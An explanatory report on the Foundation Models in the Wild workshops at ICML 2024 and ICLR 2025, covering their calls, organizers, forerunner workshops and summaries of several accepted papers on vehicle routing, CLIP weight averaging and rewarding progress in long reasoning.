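# The Foundation Models in the Wild workshop at ICML 2024 and its second edition at ICLR 2025

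## Why the workshop was held and what it asked

Foundation Models in the Wild was a one-day research workshop about what happens when people put large general-purpose AI models to practical use. It took place in Vienna on Friday 26 July 2024, from 9:00 to 17:00, as part of the week-long International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main annual meetings in the field. The workshop met at the Messe Wien congress centre, in room Straus 1 according to Microsoft's (2024) session list. It was one of 30 workshops at the conference, which had 9,095 attendees in person and online (ICML, 2024). A second edition followed in Singapore in April 2025.

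A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that its developers or others can adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the familiar example; others handle images, or images and text together. Before these models existed, a team that wanted to sort X-rays or translate contracts usually trained a separate model for each job. With a foundation model, the team starts from a model that already has broad abilities, and much of the work shifts to adapting it to the job and finding out where it fails.

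"In the wild" means in real use, where inputs, users and constraints differ from those of training and laboratory tests. A few other terms recur throughout. Adaptation means fitting a general model to a particular task or field. A hospital might train a language model further on its own discharge notes (fine-tuning), put a few worked examples into the model's input (in-context learning), or have software fetch the relevant treatment guideline before the model answers (retrieval-augmented generation). Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can make a diagnostic model developed on one hospital's patients fail on another's. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation to a court ruling that does not exist. An agent is a model that pursues a task over several steps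 by acting on an environment. To book a train, for example, it searches the timetable, fills in the form and checks the confirmation.

### What a workshop is, and what acceptance means

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so a paper at the main ICML conference counts roughly as much as a journal article does in other sciences. For 2024, ICML asked for papers of eight pages plus references and appendices, and reviewers judged them without knowing the authors' names. The reviewers were to consider how objectively the authors had established their results, the likely impact of those results, or both. ICML accepted 27.5% of submissions and published them in a permanent series of proceedings.

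ICML holds its workshops after the main programme, and its call for proposals described them as an informal forum for emerging questions. It asked for topics that leaned towards new ideas and open problems, with a good part of the day left for posters and discussion. Applicants submitted a two-page proposal by 15 February 2024 and heard back on 27 March. Four of the ten criteria in the call concerned the topic: its fit with ICML, its potential impact, its novelty, and how clearly the abstract stated a purpose. Three concerned the organizers' expertise, the diversity of organizers and speakers, and whether enough speakers had confirmed to cover the subject. The other three were room for contributed work, room for discussion, and a way to take part remotely.

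None of the ten criteria concerns the quality of the papers, which the organizers had yet to collect, so ICML judges a workshop by its plan and the people behind it. Places are also limited. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a sister conference that met in Vienna the same spring, accepted only 20 of 103 workshop proposals. Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024*, attribute that number to the rooms available. Competition at ICML has grown since. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, describe cutting 247 proposals to about 70 that would all have made great workshops, and then to 44, partly on their own taste as scientists. They too started from the criteria in the published call.

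Getting a paper accepted at a workshop is a separate and less demanding process. The organizers run the review themselves and recruit the reviewers. For the second edition of Foundation Models in the Wild, ICLR (2025) invited volunteers to review, and welcomed reviewing experience but did not require it. Reviewers did not have to read past the main text, which could be as short as two pages. Authors could submit unfinished work, or papers already under review or recently accepted elsewhere. The workshop was non-archival, so it had no official proceedings and authors could publish the same work at another venue. ICML's rules for its main conference allow this, because a workshop presentation without archival publication does not count as prior publication.

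A workshop acceptance shows that some reviewers found a paper relevant and worth discussing, but not that anyone checked its experiments closely. It also does not mean the paper is weak, because the same poster session can include both early work and finished papers that a stricter venue has already accepted.

### Two earlier meetings

Researchers studying distribution shift were already using the phrase "in the wild". A workshop series on the subject ran at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Its 2022 edition aimed to bring specialists in fields such as biomedicine and wildlife conservation together with methods researchers, and its announcement described shifts as often unavoidable in the wild. The announcement for the next edition, held in New Orleans on 15 December 2023, repeated that sentence, but the whole programme now focused on foundation models.

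Mixed results, summarized in NeurIPS (2023), prompted this turn. Fine-tuned foundation models held the best scores on several datasets in WILDS, a benchmark that tests models under distribution shift, but they still did substantially worse on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Fine-tuning could also undo part of the robustness that made foundation models attractive. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records may get better answers for its own patients but less reliable ones at a clinic across town. The workshop asked what causes this loss of robustness and how to adapt a model without it.

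It also broadened the idea of distribution shift to cover the gap between web text and almost any task a model does afterwards. On this view, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) tries to close one such gap, between text scraped from the internet and the behaviour people want from an assistant. This helps explain why a workshop about deployment would list adaptation, reliability and safety together, since each involves a model doing something other than what it was originally trained to do.

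The second forerunner stands much closer to the Vienna workshop, in wording as well as in time. ICLR hosted a workshop on Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models on 11 May 2024, also in Vienna. The text on the site of ICLR (2024) opens with the same sentence as the abstract that ICML published for July. Both go on to say that the models' effects reach from daily access to information to critical decisions in medicine and finance, and both appeal to the concerns of "stakeholders, from developers to end-users". (The conference's own record of the May workshop, at ICLR (2024), carries a shorter abstract with a different opening.)

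The May and July texts differ in their stated purpose. The urgent need in May was to make models trustworthy and aligned with human values, whereas in July it was to make them useful when deployed. According to the May text, responsible design and oversight decide whether societal norms, equity and fairness survive. The corresponding sentence in the July text calls for adaptivity, reliability and efficiency. Both texts mention drug discovery, education and clinical health, but the question changed from how knowledge from those fields could make models more reliable to how the models' knowledge could serve those fields.

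Several of the May workshop's questions do not appear in the July call. They included how to trace unreliable behaviour to its causes in training data, objectives or learned weights, whether theory could guarantee reliability, and how to assess potentially harmful capabilities and predict the consequences of misuse. The May topics also included the alignment of models with potentially superhuman abilities. The July call omitted this too, and added questions about privacy, computing cost and speed.

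Huaxiu Yao of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill was the only person to organize both workshops, and was also the contact for the May one. James Zou of Stanford, an organizer in July, gave an invited talk in May. This overlap probably explains the common text. Proposals to ICML were due five days after the May workshop's extended deadline for papers, so the two were in preparation at the same time and the July workshop was not a response to the May one. Its link to the NeurIPS series is weaker. None of the nine organizers listed for NeurIPS's *Workshop on Distribution Shifts* in 2023 helped to organize the July workshop, but one of them, Pang Wei Koh, co-organized the May workshop at ICLR, and another, Rebecca Roelofs, was one of the three chairs of ICML's workshop programme in 2024.

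### The four questions

The Vienna call grouped its concerns under four headings. The first, real-world adaptation, covered how to use a foundation model's broad knowledge in a specific domain. This is technically difficult because the training data seldom resemble data from the domain. Text from the web, for example, includes a lot of writing about medicine but relatively little of the abbreviated prose of clinical notes. Data from the domain are often scarce or confidential, and, as the NeurIPS workshop had stressed, training on them can make the model less robust elsewhere.

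Under reliability and responsibility, the call included questions about how models can work outside their training distribution and how to deal with hallucination and privacy. A language model can write just as fluently about a drug it has barely encountered as about aspirin, so readers get little warning that the input is unlike most of its training data. Privacy is a separate problem, because even a very accurate model can memorize pieces of its training data, including personal details, and reproduce them later.

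Safety, ethics and fairness in society, the vaguest of the four questions, covered bias and unethical use. Part of this can be measured. For example, a model with a high average score can fail systematically for one demographic group, and a test that reports only the average will not show this. But someone still has to decide which groups to compare, which errors matter most and what counts as unethical use, and the call gave no guidance on those decisions.

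Practical limitations in deployment is the most concrete topic. The call listed system constraints, computational costs, barriers to acquiring data and response time requirements. A large model has to fit in the memory of the machine that runs it, and a language model needs a new round of computation for each piece of its answer. A clinic may be unable to run the model that scored best in the laboratory if it cannot send records outside the building and its doctors will wait a few seconds at most.

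In practice, addressing one of the questions in the call can make another harder. Compressing a model to fit the clinic's server may change how often it hallucinates, and the change may be worse for rare conditions than for common ones. Safety filters on a model's output add delay and cost. These trade-offs are much of the reason deployment is a research subject and not just an engineering chore. Agents and multi-step reasoning do not appear in the 2024 call, but the organizers gave reasoning and planning their own heading the following year.

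### The organizers

Thirteen people organized the Vienna workshop, and their fields match the four questions fairly well. ICML's programme lists their names without affiliations, but the second edition's site lists Xinyu Yang and Beidi Chen at Carnegie Mellon University, Philip Torr at the University of Oxford, and Junlin Han at both Oxford and Meta AI.

Chen and Bilge Acun, a researcher at Meta who studies the computing systems behind AI, covered efficiency. Chen also co-organized a workshop on efficient systems for foundation models that met the same day. Kamalika Chaudhuri, of the University of California San Diego and Meta AI, and Giulia Fanti of Carnegie Mellon are both known for work on privacy. Yao studies distribution shift and reliability. Zou works on machine learning for biology and medicine, and two of the call's three example domains come from those fields. Torr, Han and Shengbang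 Tong, a doctoral student at New York University, work on computer vision, and Lianhui Qin works on reasoning in language models. Hao Wang and Cathy Wu were also organizers.

The team consists of machine-learning researchers, several with ties to Meta. None of the people named above is an ethicist, a lawyer or a social scientist, although the call promised to deal with ethics and fairness in society. This may help explain why that part of the call is so thin.

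### Safety in two rooms

While the workshop met in Straus 1 at ICML 2024, another on the Next Generation of AI Safety met in Hall A1 of the same building. The safety workshop's abstract named five trends. The first was agents, which raised worries about unintended consequences and exploitation by adversaries. The second was models that handle audio, images and video, and the third was chatbots built for personal interaction, which pose risks to privacy and may create echo chambers. The fourth was the use of AI in law, medicine and mental health. The fifth was "Dangerous Capabilities", the possibility that people could use a model to obtain or generate information about bioweapons or methods of cyberattack.

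The two workshops overlap almost completely on sensitive applications, since both covered the risk of a clinician relying on a wrong answer. They differ on dangerous capabilities. The Foundation Models in the Wild call puts safety under the same heading as ethics and fairness, and nearly all the harms it describes come from a model working badly: it invents a fact, leaks a record or treats a group unfairly. Only the mention of unethical use points to deliberate misuse, and the call does not develop it. A model that gives correct instructions for an attack is working well by most of the measures suggested by the other three questions, and making it more reliable and cheaper to run would, if anything, make the misuse easier.

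This looks more like a division of labour than a disagreement. Yao had helped to put harmful capabilities on the agenda in May, and the record of ICML's *Next Generation of AI Safety* lists a paper that Yao and Torr co-wrote.

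## The talks and papers in Vienna

The day in Vienna combined invited talks, posters and orals, which are accepted papers whose authors also give a short talk. David Alvarez-Melis, a machine-learning researcher at Harvard University, gave the second invited talk. Some of his research is on measuring how different two datasets are, which would suit a workshop that covers distribution shift, but ICML's event page for his *Invited Talk 2* (2024) has no title or abstract. It is unclear who the other invited speakers were, which other papers were orals, how many papers the organizers accepted, or whether any won an award.

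Two of the accepted papers deal with adaptation. One tries to make a specialized model general enough to cover a family of delivery-planning problems. The other concerns CLIP, a general model of images and text that many teams adapt to narrower tasks.

### One model for many delivery problems

The second oral, *RouteFinder* (Berto, Hua and colleagues, 2024), was about vehicle routing. The goal in a vehicle routing problem is to find the best plan for a fleet to serve a set of customers, usually the one with the shortest total distance. Trying every plan soon becomes impractical as the number of customers grows. One truck with 10 customers has 1,814,400 possible round trips, counting a trip and its reverse as one, and with 20 customers about 1.2 quintillion. The problems are NP-hard, and no known efficient method finds the best plan in every case.

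Real fleets also work under different rules, and a small change in the rules can change the best plan completely. In an invented example, a depot serves a bakery 3 km east and a café 4 km north, with 5 km of road between the two customers. The depot has plenty of trucks, each drives 1 km per minute, unloading takes no time, and the only aim is to minimize total distance.

| Extra rule | Shortest plan | Total distance |
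|---|---|---|
| None | One truck visits both customers and returns | 12 km |
| The café needs its delivery within 5 minutes | One truck visits the café first, then the bakery, and returns | 12 km |
| No truck may drive more than 10 km | Two trucks make separate round trips | 14 km |
| Trucks need not return to the depot | Two trucks each make a one-way trip | 7 km |

A model that had learned only the first version of the problem would break the rule in the third row and drive an unnecessary kilometre in the fourth, where one truck needs at least 8 km to visit both customers. Before RouteFinder, much of the research on neural networks for routing dealt with one variant at a time, much as language research did before foundation models.

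Berto and colleagues treat every variant as a special case of one larger problem that has all the possible rules, which they call attributes. Setting a rule to a value that imposes no limit switches it off. For example, a café with an unlimited delivery window has no deadline, and a truck with an unlimited range has no distance limit. The plain problem in the first row is the larger problem with all the extra rules switched off. One model can therefore receive every variant in the same format.

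The number of variants grows quickly because rules combine. Three rules that are either on or off, plus a fourth with three settings, give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, the same as the number of variants on which Berto and colleagues tested their model. A score on 24 variants is therefore less broad than it may sound, since a handful of rules can produce all of them. The test is still useful because a dispatcher faces the rules in combination.

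### How the model learns

RouteFinder uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward for good results. In the usual version for routing, the model builds a plan one stop at a time, giving each permitted next stop a probability and picking one. The reward for a complete plan is its total distance with a minus sign, so shorter plans receive higher rewards. Nobody has to supply correct answers, which is a big advantage for problems whose best answers take a lot of computation to find.

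The basic update to the model's weights θ follows the direction

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid x),$$

where x is the problem, a is the plan, π is the probability that the model gives to that plan, R is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward of several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes two attempts at the plain problem in the table and produces plans of 12 and 14 km. The rewards are −12 and −14, and the baseline is −13. The first plan scores +1, so the update makes it more likely, and the second scores −1 and becomes less likely.

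If a model trained on many variants but used only one per update, it could improve at one set of rules and then lose part of that improvement when it trained on the next. Berto and colleagues mix variants within each update. They built a simulator that makes this practical by handling any combination of attributes in parallel, and they report that mixing made training converge much more robustly.

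The model's input must also specify which rules apply. Some information describes a single customer, such as the size of an order or a delivery deadline, while some describes the whole problem, such as whether trucks have to return. RouteFinder uses what Berto and colleagues call Global Feature Embeddings to convert information about the whole problem into the model's internal representation. Without this information, the model would receive the same input for the first and last rows of the table, which have the same map and customers, and it could not give the right plan for both.

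### Adding a rule the model has never seen

A company may have a rule that was not among the attributes used in training, so the pretrained model has no input for it. Training a new model from scratch would solve this but discard everything the old one had learned about routes.

Berto and colleagues' answer is a fine-tuning method, Efficient Adapter Layers, that extends the model's input to take new attributes. In its simplest form, the first layer of the old model computes h = Wx, where x holds the known attributes and W holds learned weights. The extended layer computes

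$$h = Wx + Vz,$$

where z holds the new attributes and V holds new weights. If V starts at zero, the extended model initially behaves exactly like the old one, and fine-tuning can then teach it what the new rule means. The addition is tiny. In a model whose internal vectors have 128 entries, one new number per customer needs 128 new weights in this layer.

However, starting from zero protects the old abilities only at the beginning. If fine-tuning also changes the old weights, the model may get worse at the variants it could already handle. A company that still needs those variants would have to retest the model on them after adding the new rule.

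### How strong the evidence is

In their workshop abstract, Berto and colleagues describe the results as competitive with recent multi-task learning models, which are other neural networks trained on several routing variants. This supports the case for one shared model, but it does not by itself show that a delivery company should replace its existing software.

In slides from 2026, Berto and colleagues make a bolder case for reinforcement learning in this kind of problem. They list better solutions than traditional methods, fast and scalable solvers, and less reliance on manual design. The speed claim is the easiest to accept, because a trained network can produce a plan in a fraction of the time a conventional solver needs. Whether the solutions are better depends heavily on which traditional method they are compared with and how long it is allowed to run. At the time of the workshop, good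 conventional solvers were still the usual standard for quality. Two of RouteFinder's authors, Niels Wouda and Leon Lan, had helped write one, PyVRP.

For a business, the choice depends on how often plans change. A supermarket that plans tomorrow's deliveries overnight can let a solver search for an hour and has little reason to accept even slightly longer routes. A courier company that has to replan whenever an order arrives may prefer to get a slightly worse plan immediately. Real roads also have traffic, closures and one-way streets, and a model that does well on many variants may not handle these. Errors in routing are easy to measure in kilometres, but the underlying problem is the same distribution shift that the workshop raised for language and vision models.

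### What became of RouteFinder

After Vienna, a February 2025 version of *RouteFinder* doubled the number of variants from 24 to 48, according to the release notes in AI4CO's code repository. Adding one on-or-off rule is enough to double the count, so the increase again reflects combinations of rules more than 24 unrelated new tasks.

A revised version of *RouteFinder* appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. It keeps the central idea but gives more weight to the design of the model and its training. It uses a more modern transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to encode the problem. Mixing variants within an update, now called mixed batch training, is one of two named training techniques. The other adjusts for differences in the size of rewards between variants. In the table, the best possible plan is 7 km under one rule and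 14 km under another, so without this adjustment, variants with long routes could have too much influence on training.

The revised *RouteFinder* was a poster at ICML 2026, two years after the oral in Vienna. The workshop was non-archival, so the authors could publish the paper again.

### Averaging two versions of a model

The second paper, *Unveiling CLIP Dynamics* (Abdolahpourrostam, Sanyal and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024), is more theoretical. It is about linear mode connectivity and how it relates to generalization, which is a model's performance on data it did not train on. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with their captions. It can sort pictures into categories that a user describes in words, often without further training, which made it a common starting point for fine-tuning.

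Linear mode connectivity concerns what lies between two trained models. Suppose two versions of CLIP have the same structure and weights θ₀ and θ₁. One can blend them by averaging each pair of corresponding weights:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

At α = 0 this gives the first model, at α = 1 the second, and at α = 0.5 an equal blend. The blend need not work, because two networks can solve the same task with very different weights. Two models are linearly connected if the error stays low all the way from one to the other, and separated by a barrier if it rises sharply in between.

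As a hypothetical example, if the two models misclassify 20% and 24% of a set of images, their average error is 22%. An equal blend of the two has no barrier at that point if its error is 22% or less, but an error of 60% would mean a barrier of 38 percentage points. A full check involves measuring the error at many values of α, since it could rise somewhere other than the midpoint.

This is useful in adaptation because fine-tuning can make CLIP less robust, the problem that the 2023 NeurIPS workshop had stressed. If the original and fine-tuned models are linearly connected, a team can try blending them into a single model that keeps some of the strengths of each. The blend takes no more computation to run than either model alone, while running both on every image and combining their answers would take roughly twice as much.

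Two models may be connected when the team measures error on images like those used for fine-tuning, but have a barrier on images from another camera, hospital or country. A blend chosen only on familiar images could therefore fail in the conditions it was supposed to help with. To choose α, the team needs separate images from those conditions, which are often the ones it has fewest of.

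## The second edition in Singapore and the organizers' later survey

The second edition met nine months after Vienna, on Sunday 27 April 2025, during ICLR in Singapore. People could attend in person or online. Workshops had to compete for a place on the programme, as ICLR received 122 workshop proposals for the 2025 conference (ICLR, 2026).

ICLR's *Foundation Models in the Wild* (2025) invited tiny papers of 2 to 4 pages and long papers of 6 to 9, not counting references and appendices. ICLR had just closed its separate track for tiny papers and now required every workshop to accept short ones, according to ICLR's *2nd Workshop on Navigating and Addressing Data Problems for Foundation Models* (2025). The requirement was meant to promote inclusion, and short-paper authors could apply for financial help to attend.

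Review was double-blind. Submissions closed on 10 February and decisions were due on 5 March, which left about three weeks for reviewing. The organizers kept reviews and rejected papers private, so outsiders cannot easily judge how selective the workshop was. Like the first edition, it was non-archival.

### What changed in the four questions

The organizers again grouped their concerns under four headings, but not the same four.

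| Vienna, July 2024 | Singapore, April 2025 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world adaptation | In-the-wild adaptation | Names retrieval-augmented generation, in-context learning and fine-tuning as methods |
| (none) | Reasoning and planning | New |
| Reliability and responsibility | Reliability and responsibility | Takes in safety, ethics and fairness |
| Safety, ethics and fairness in society | (none) | No longer a separate question |
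| Practical limitations in deployment | Practical limitations in deployment | Adds memory, and the cost of inference-time scaling and long inputs |

The second edition added a question about tasks in which a model has to get several steps right. The examples were mathematics, theorem proving, writing code, planning for robots, and questions whose answers combine facts from several places. The organizers also added agents to the list of topics. Reliability is harder to achieve on tasks with many steps because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a 10-step task without a mistake about 60% of the time, and a 20-step task about 36% of the time. A model that checks its own work can do better, but a good score on single questions is weak evidence of reliability on long tasks.

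Safety, ethics and fairness lost the most space in the 2025 call. They had their own heading in 2024 but were now three words in a list that also included hallucination and privacy. The new call no longer mentioned unethical use.

The organizers may still have been interested in the subject. Three of them, Xinyu Yang, Mohit Bansal and Huaxiu Yao, also helped to organize *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2025), the successor to the May 2024 workshop on reliable and responsible models. ICML scheduled it for July 2025, and its topics included potential harm to society, governance, real-time monitoring and the alignment of models with potentially superhuman abilities. Submissions opened two days after the Singapore meeting. The organizers probably divided the subject between the two workshops, although they did not give their reasons.

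### Longer reasoning and its cost

The additions on reasoning and on cost probably both stem from new reasoning models. In September 2024, two months after Vienna, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey that many of the workshop's organizers co-wrote, lists both among the models that reason better by using more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. This approach is also called inference-time scaling.

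When a model improves through more training, the developer pays most of the cost once, but with test-time compute, whoever runs the model pays again for every question. This makes reasoning a deployment problem as well as a research problem.

If a model generates 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, a 200-token answer takes 4 seconds. If it first generates 8,000 tokens of reasoning, it produces 41 times as much text and the user waits 164 seconds. A clinic whose doctors will wait only a few seconds cannot use the model this way, however good its answers are.

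Long inputs mainly strain memory. For each token in its input, a standard language model stores numbers that it needs again when it generates the answer. The memory this takes is roughly

$$M = 2\,L\,d\,b\,n,$$

where L is the number of layers, d the number of values in each of the two vectors that a layer stores per token, b the bytes per value, and n the number of tokens. A fairly small model with 8 billion weights might have L = 32, d = 1,024 and b = 2. A patient file of 100,000 tokens then needs about 13 GB, nearly as much as the 16 GB for the weights themselves. Each additional file that the clinic processes at the same time needs its own 13 GB.

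The organizers named neither o1 nor R1 in their call, so it is an inference that these models prompted the new wording. The timing fits o1 better. Workshop proposals for ICML had been due about five months before the workshops, and if ICLR's schedule was similar, the organizers had chosen their topics before R1 appeared. Authors had only three weeks between R1's release and the paper deadline.

### A mostly new team

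ICLR's record of *The 2nd Workshop on Foundation Models in the Wild* lists thirteen organizers. Five of them, Xinyu Yang, Beidi Chen, Junlin Han, Philip Torr and Yao, were also among the thirteen organizers of the Vienna workshop. The eight newcomers were Bansal, Pavel Izmailov, Jinqi Luo, Pang Wei Koh, Weijia Shi, Songlin Yang, Luke Zettlemoyer and Jiaheng Zhang. The workshop's site at ICLR lists two more organizers, Wenjie Qu and Zhaoyang Wang.

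The change brought in more expertise on language models. Zettlemoyer, Shi and Koh, all at the University of Washington, have worked on retrieval, and Songlin Yang of MIT designs models that process long inputs with less computation. These interests fit the new wording on adaptation and efficiency well. But the team no longer included Vienna's two privacy specialists, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Giulia Fanti, or James Zou, who works on medicine and biology. Fanti joined the team for the ICML workshop in July 2025, which supports the idea of a division of labour.

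The new team also had closer ties to the workshop's forerunners. Yao, Bansal, Izmailov and Koh had all organized ICLR's *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2024), and Koh had also worked on the NeurIPS series.

### Ten speakers and no coffee break

The invited speakers in ICLR's final programme were René Vidal, Jean Kossaifi, Xinyun Chen, Junchi Yan, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Reza Shokri, Le Song, Yuandong Tian, Chelsea Finn and Guohao Li. An earlier list of eight on the workshop's site included Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology and Jie Tang of Tsinghua University, who are not in the final programme. Kossaifi, Yan, Song and Li were not on the earlier list.

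The extra talks crowded the schedule. Li spoke during the half-hour set aside for the afternoon break in the earlier timetable. Yan's talk has no time in the programme, but it is numbered between Chen's and Hashimoto's, which puts it in the gap at 10:00. The organizers raised the number of oral presentations from the planned ten to twelve and cut each from six minutes to five.

ICLR's programme lists the invited talks without titles, and the page for Vidal (2025) has a recording but no abstract, but the speakers' research gives some idea of the range. Chen, of Google DeepMind, works on reasoning and code generation, Finn on robot learning, and Li on systems of several cooperating agents, so the new question was well represented. Shokri, known for methods that test whether a model reveals which records were in its training data, partly made up for the loss of privacy specialists among the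 organizers.

### A survey with another workshop's title

The survey that lists o1 and R1, by Yang and colleagues, has 52 authors. They posted the final version on 4 February 2026, but *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* dates the paper to 2025. Twelve of the fifteen organizers listed on the Singapore workshop's site co-wrote it, as did Zou and Shengbang Tong from the Vienna team. David Alvarez-Melis, who spoke in Vienna, and Vidal, who spoke in Singapore, also took part in the survey.

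If the survey grew out of a workshop at all, it more likely came from the other workshop series than from Foundation Models in the Wild. It has the same title as that series, and six organizers of the series' first meeting co-wrote it. Yang and colleagues do not mention either edition of Foundation Models in the Wild in their introduction or conclusion.

Yang and colleagues define reliability as a model's ability to perform its intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under difficult conditions such as distribution shift. They define responsibility as how well its behaviour aligns with ethical principles and society's values, including fairness, privacy, security and transparency. A model can have one without the other. For example, a hospital assistant that correctly answers any question about any patient, no matter who asks, could be very reliable but irresponsible.

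The survey covers nine dimensions:

- bias and fairness
- alignment with human values
- security
- privacy
- hallucination
- uncertainty
- distribution shift
- explainability, or how far people can understand why a model produced an output
- detection of AI-generated content

Most of these fall under the third Singapore question. The chapter on distribution shift covers adaptation through in-context learning, retrieval and fine-tuning. The survey has no chapter on reasoning or deployment cost, the main topics added in 2025.

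The discussion of how the dimensions conflict may be the most useful part. Adversarial training, for example, teaches a model to resist deliberately misleading inputs by exposing it to them, but it can lower performance more for some demographic groups than for others. Similarly, developers can edit a model to remove sensitive information, but Yang and colleagues cite work in which attackers recovered deleted information by querying the model repeatedly.

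Yang and colleagues limit their scope to models "used as intended by their developers" and leave deliberate misuse to other research. This is reasonable for so large a subject, but the boundary is hard to keep. The security chapter covers attacks on models, and the final chapter discusses election misinformation, voice cloning and personalized fraud. Like the Vienna call, the survey lacks a systematic treatment of a model that works correctly for someone with harmful aims.

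The literature review stops at May 2025, one month after the Singapore workshop, although the introduction mentions some later models, such as GPT-5. Some of the evidence is older, such as the finding that language models are poor at recognizing AI-written text, which comes from tests of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. The survey is therefore a better guide to the kinds of problems that arise in deployment than to how often current models have them.

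### From unfamiliar inputs to false answers

The survey's last chapter links three of the nine dimensions in a causal chain: distribution shift, misjudged uncertainty and hallucination. When an input is unlike its training data, a model often fails to detect that the input is unfamiliar and makes an overconfident prediction based on prior knowledge that may not apply. The result can be a hallucination, in which the model gives the user a false statement.

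One remedy is to train models to express uncertainty or decline to answer. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal state often contains information about whether it can answer correctly. One method rewards a speaker model when a second model, the listener, accepts its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones, and penalizes it when the listener does the opposite. This training favors sounding confident only when the speaker is likely to be right.

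A simple calculation shows both the appeal of this remedy and its weakness. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs 4, and declining scores 0. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p-4(1-p)=5p-4,$$

so the model should answer only when p is above 80%. On familiar clinical notes it is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and it gains 0.5 points per question on average. On notes from another hospital, full of unfamiliar abbreviations, it might still be 90% confident but right only 60% of the time. It would answer every question and lose a point on each, on average.

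The rule fails here because it relies on the model's confidence, which is unreliable on unfamiliar input. Yang and colleagues recognize this difficulty and call for research on "unknown unknowns", cases in which nothing in the model's internal state reflects its ignorance. These cases often involve unfamiliar data, so the remedy may be least effective on the inputs for which it is most needed in deployment.

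The chain is plausible and useful for diagnosis, but the chapter assembles it from earlier studies and does not estimate what share of hallucinations it explains. Models also produce false statements about familiar subjects, so a hospital that detected every unfamiliar input would still have to check the answers to the rest.

### No third edition in 2026

No third edition appears on the published lists of 2026 workshops at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. ICLR held 40 workshops in Rio de Janeiro, Neu and Paquette name 43 of the 44 at ICML, and the preliminary list of NeurIPS (2026) has 102 for December. It is not known whether the organizers proposed a third edition.

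They would have faced stiffer competition and some new obstacles. Neu and Paquette sometimes had to choose between another edition of an existing workshop and a new group with the same topic, and they decided case by case. NeurIPS now allows at most eight organizers per workshop, so the Singapore team would have had to drop at least five organizers.

A separate workshop series now applies the phrase "in the wild" to agents. ICLR hosted *Agents in the Wild*, a workshop on the safety and security of agents that act autonomously in real use, in 2026. None of its eight organizers had organized either edition of Foundation Models in the Wild. The series had a second meeting at ICML and a third on the NeurIPS list in the same year. Other parts of Foundation Models in the Wild's original agenda now have their own workshops. ICLR had one on monitoring models as their input data change, and the NeurIPS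 list includes one on running foundation models on users' devices.

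## What the papers of the second edition found

ICLR's programme for Singapore included twelve oral presentations. Two were about long reasoning, two about testing models, and three about design and 3D scenes, including robot bodies and underwater terrain. The other five covered retrieval, agents, choosing a cost-effective model for each question, network architecture, and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). The programme also included an awards session, but ICLR's *Best Paper Awards and Closing Remarks* (2025) does not name the winners.

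### Rewarding progress in a long answer

The first oral was about the compute used in long reasoning, a new topic in the 2025 call. Developers often train reasoning models with outcome rewards. On a maths problem, for example, the model receives 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this encourages wasteful reasoning. If a model finds the solution early and then writes another thousand unnecessary words, the reward strengthens the useful and the useless parts equally.

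They found signs of this in a model with 32 billion weights from the DeepSeek-R1 family. They cut its reasoning into episodes at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and made it answer after different numbers of episodes. In solutions with 41 to 45 episodes, accuracy sometimes fell as the model went on. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote among several quick answers often worked better.

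Their method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), adds a reward for progress along the way. If J_j is the chance that the model answers correctly when it has to stop after episode j, the progress in that episode is

$$r_j = J_j - J_{j-1}.$$

Suppose the chance of success is 20% before any reasoning, 60% after one episode, still 60% after two, and 90% after three. The progress of the three episodes is 0.4, 0 and 0.3, so the second gets no bonus. An episode that contains no correct answer can still get a bonus if it makes success more likely, for example by ruling out a bad approach.

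In the reinforcement-learning version, the model reasons up to a random point. From there, half of its attempts answer immediately and the other half keep reasoning. Training compares the rewards of these attempts, so it favours further reasoning only when that earns a higher reward than answering immediately.

Qu and colleagues trained two small models, each with 1.5 billion weights, and tested them on five sets of maths problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

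| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and length penalty | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5 | 55.0 | 50.8 | 55.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | – | 47.1 |

The abstract's "2-3x relative gain" is a ratio of improvements, 1.4 points against 0.5 for the first model and 2.2 against 1.1 for the second. MRT's lead is about one percentage point. Its largest lead on any one test was 2.7 points on AIME 2024, or less than one of its 30 competition problems, though the result averages 20 attempts at each. Qu and colleagues expected small gains because both models had already had similar training.

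The reductions in computation are larger. MRT needed 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens than outcome-only training to reach the same accuracy, and about five times fewer than the R1-based starting model on AIME 2024. However, these figures come from sampling several solutions to each problem and taking a majority vote. Individual answers were only slightly shorter than with outcome-only training, so someone who asks a question once would wait almost as long. The length penalty shortened answers more but clearly reduced accuracy.

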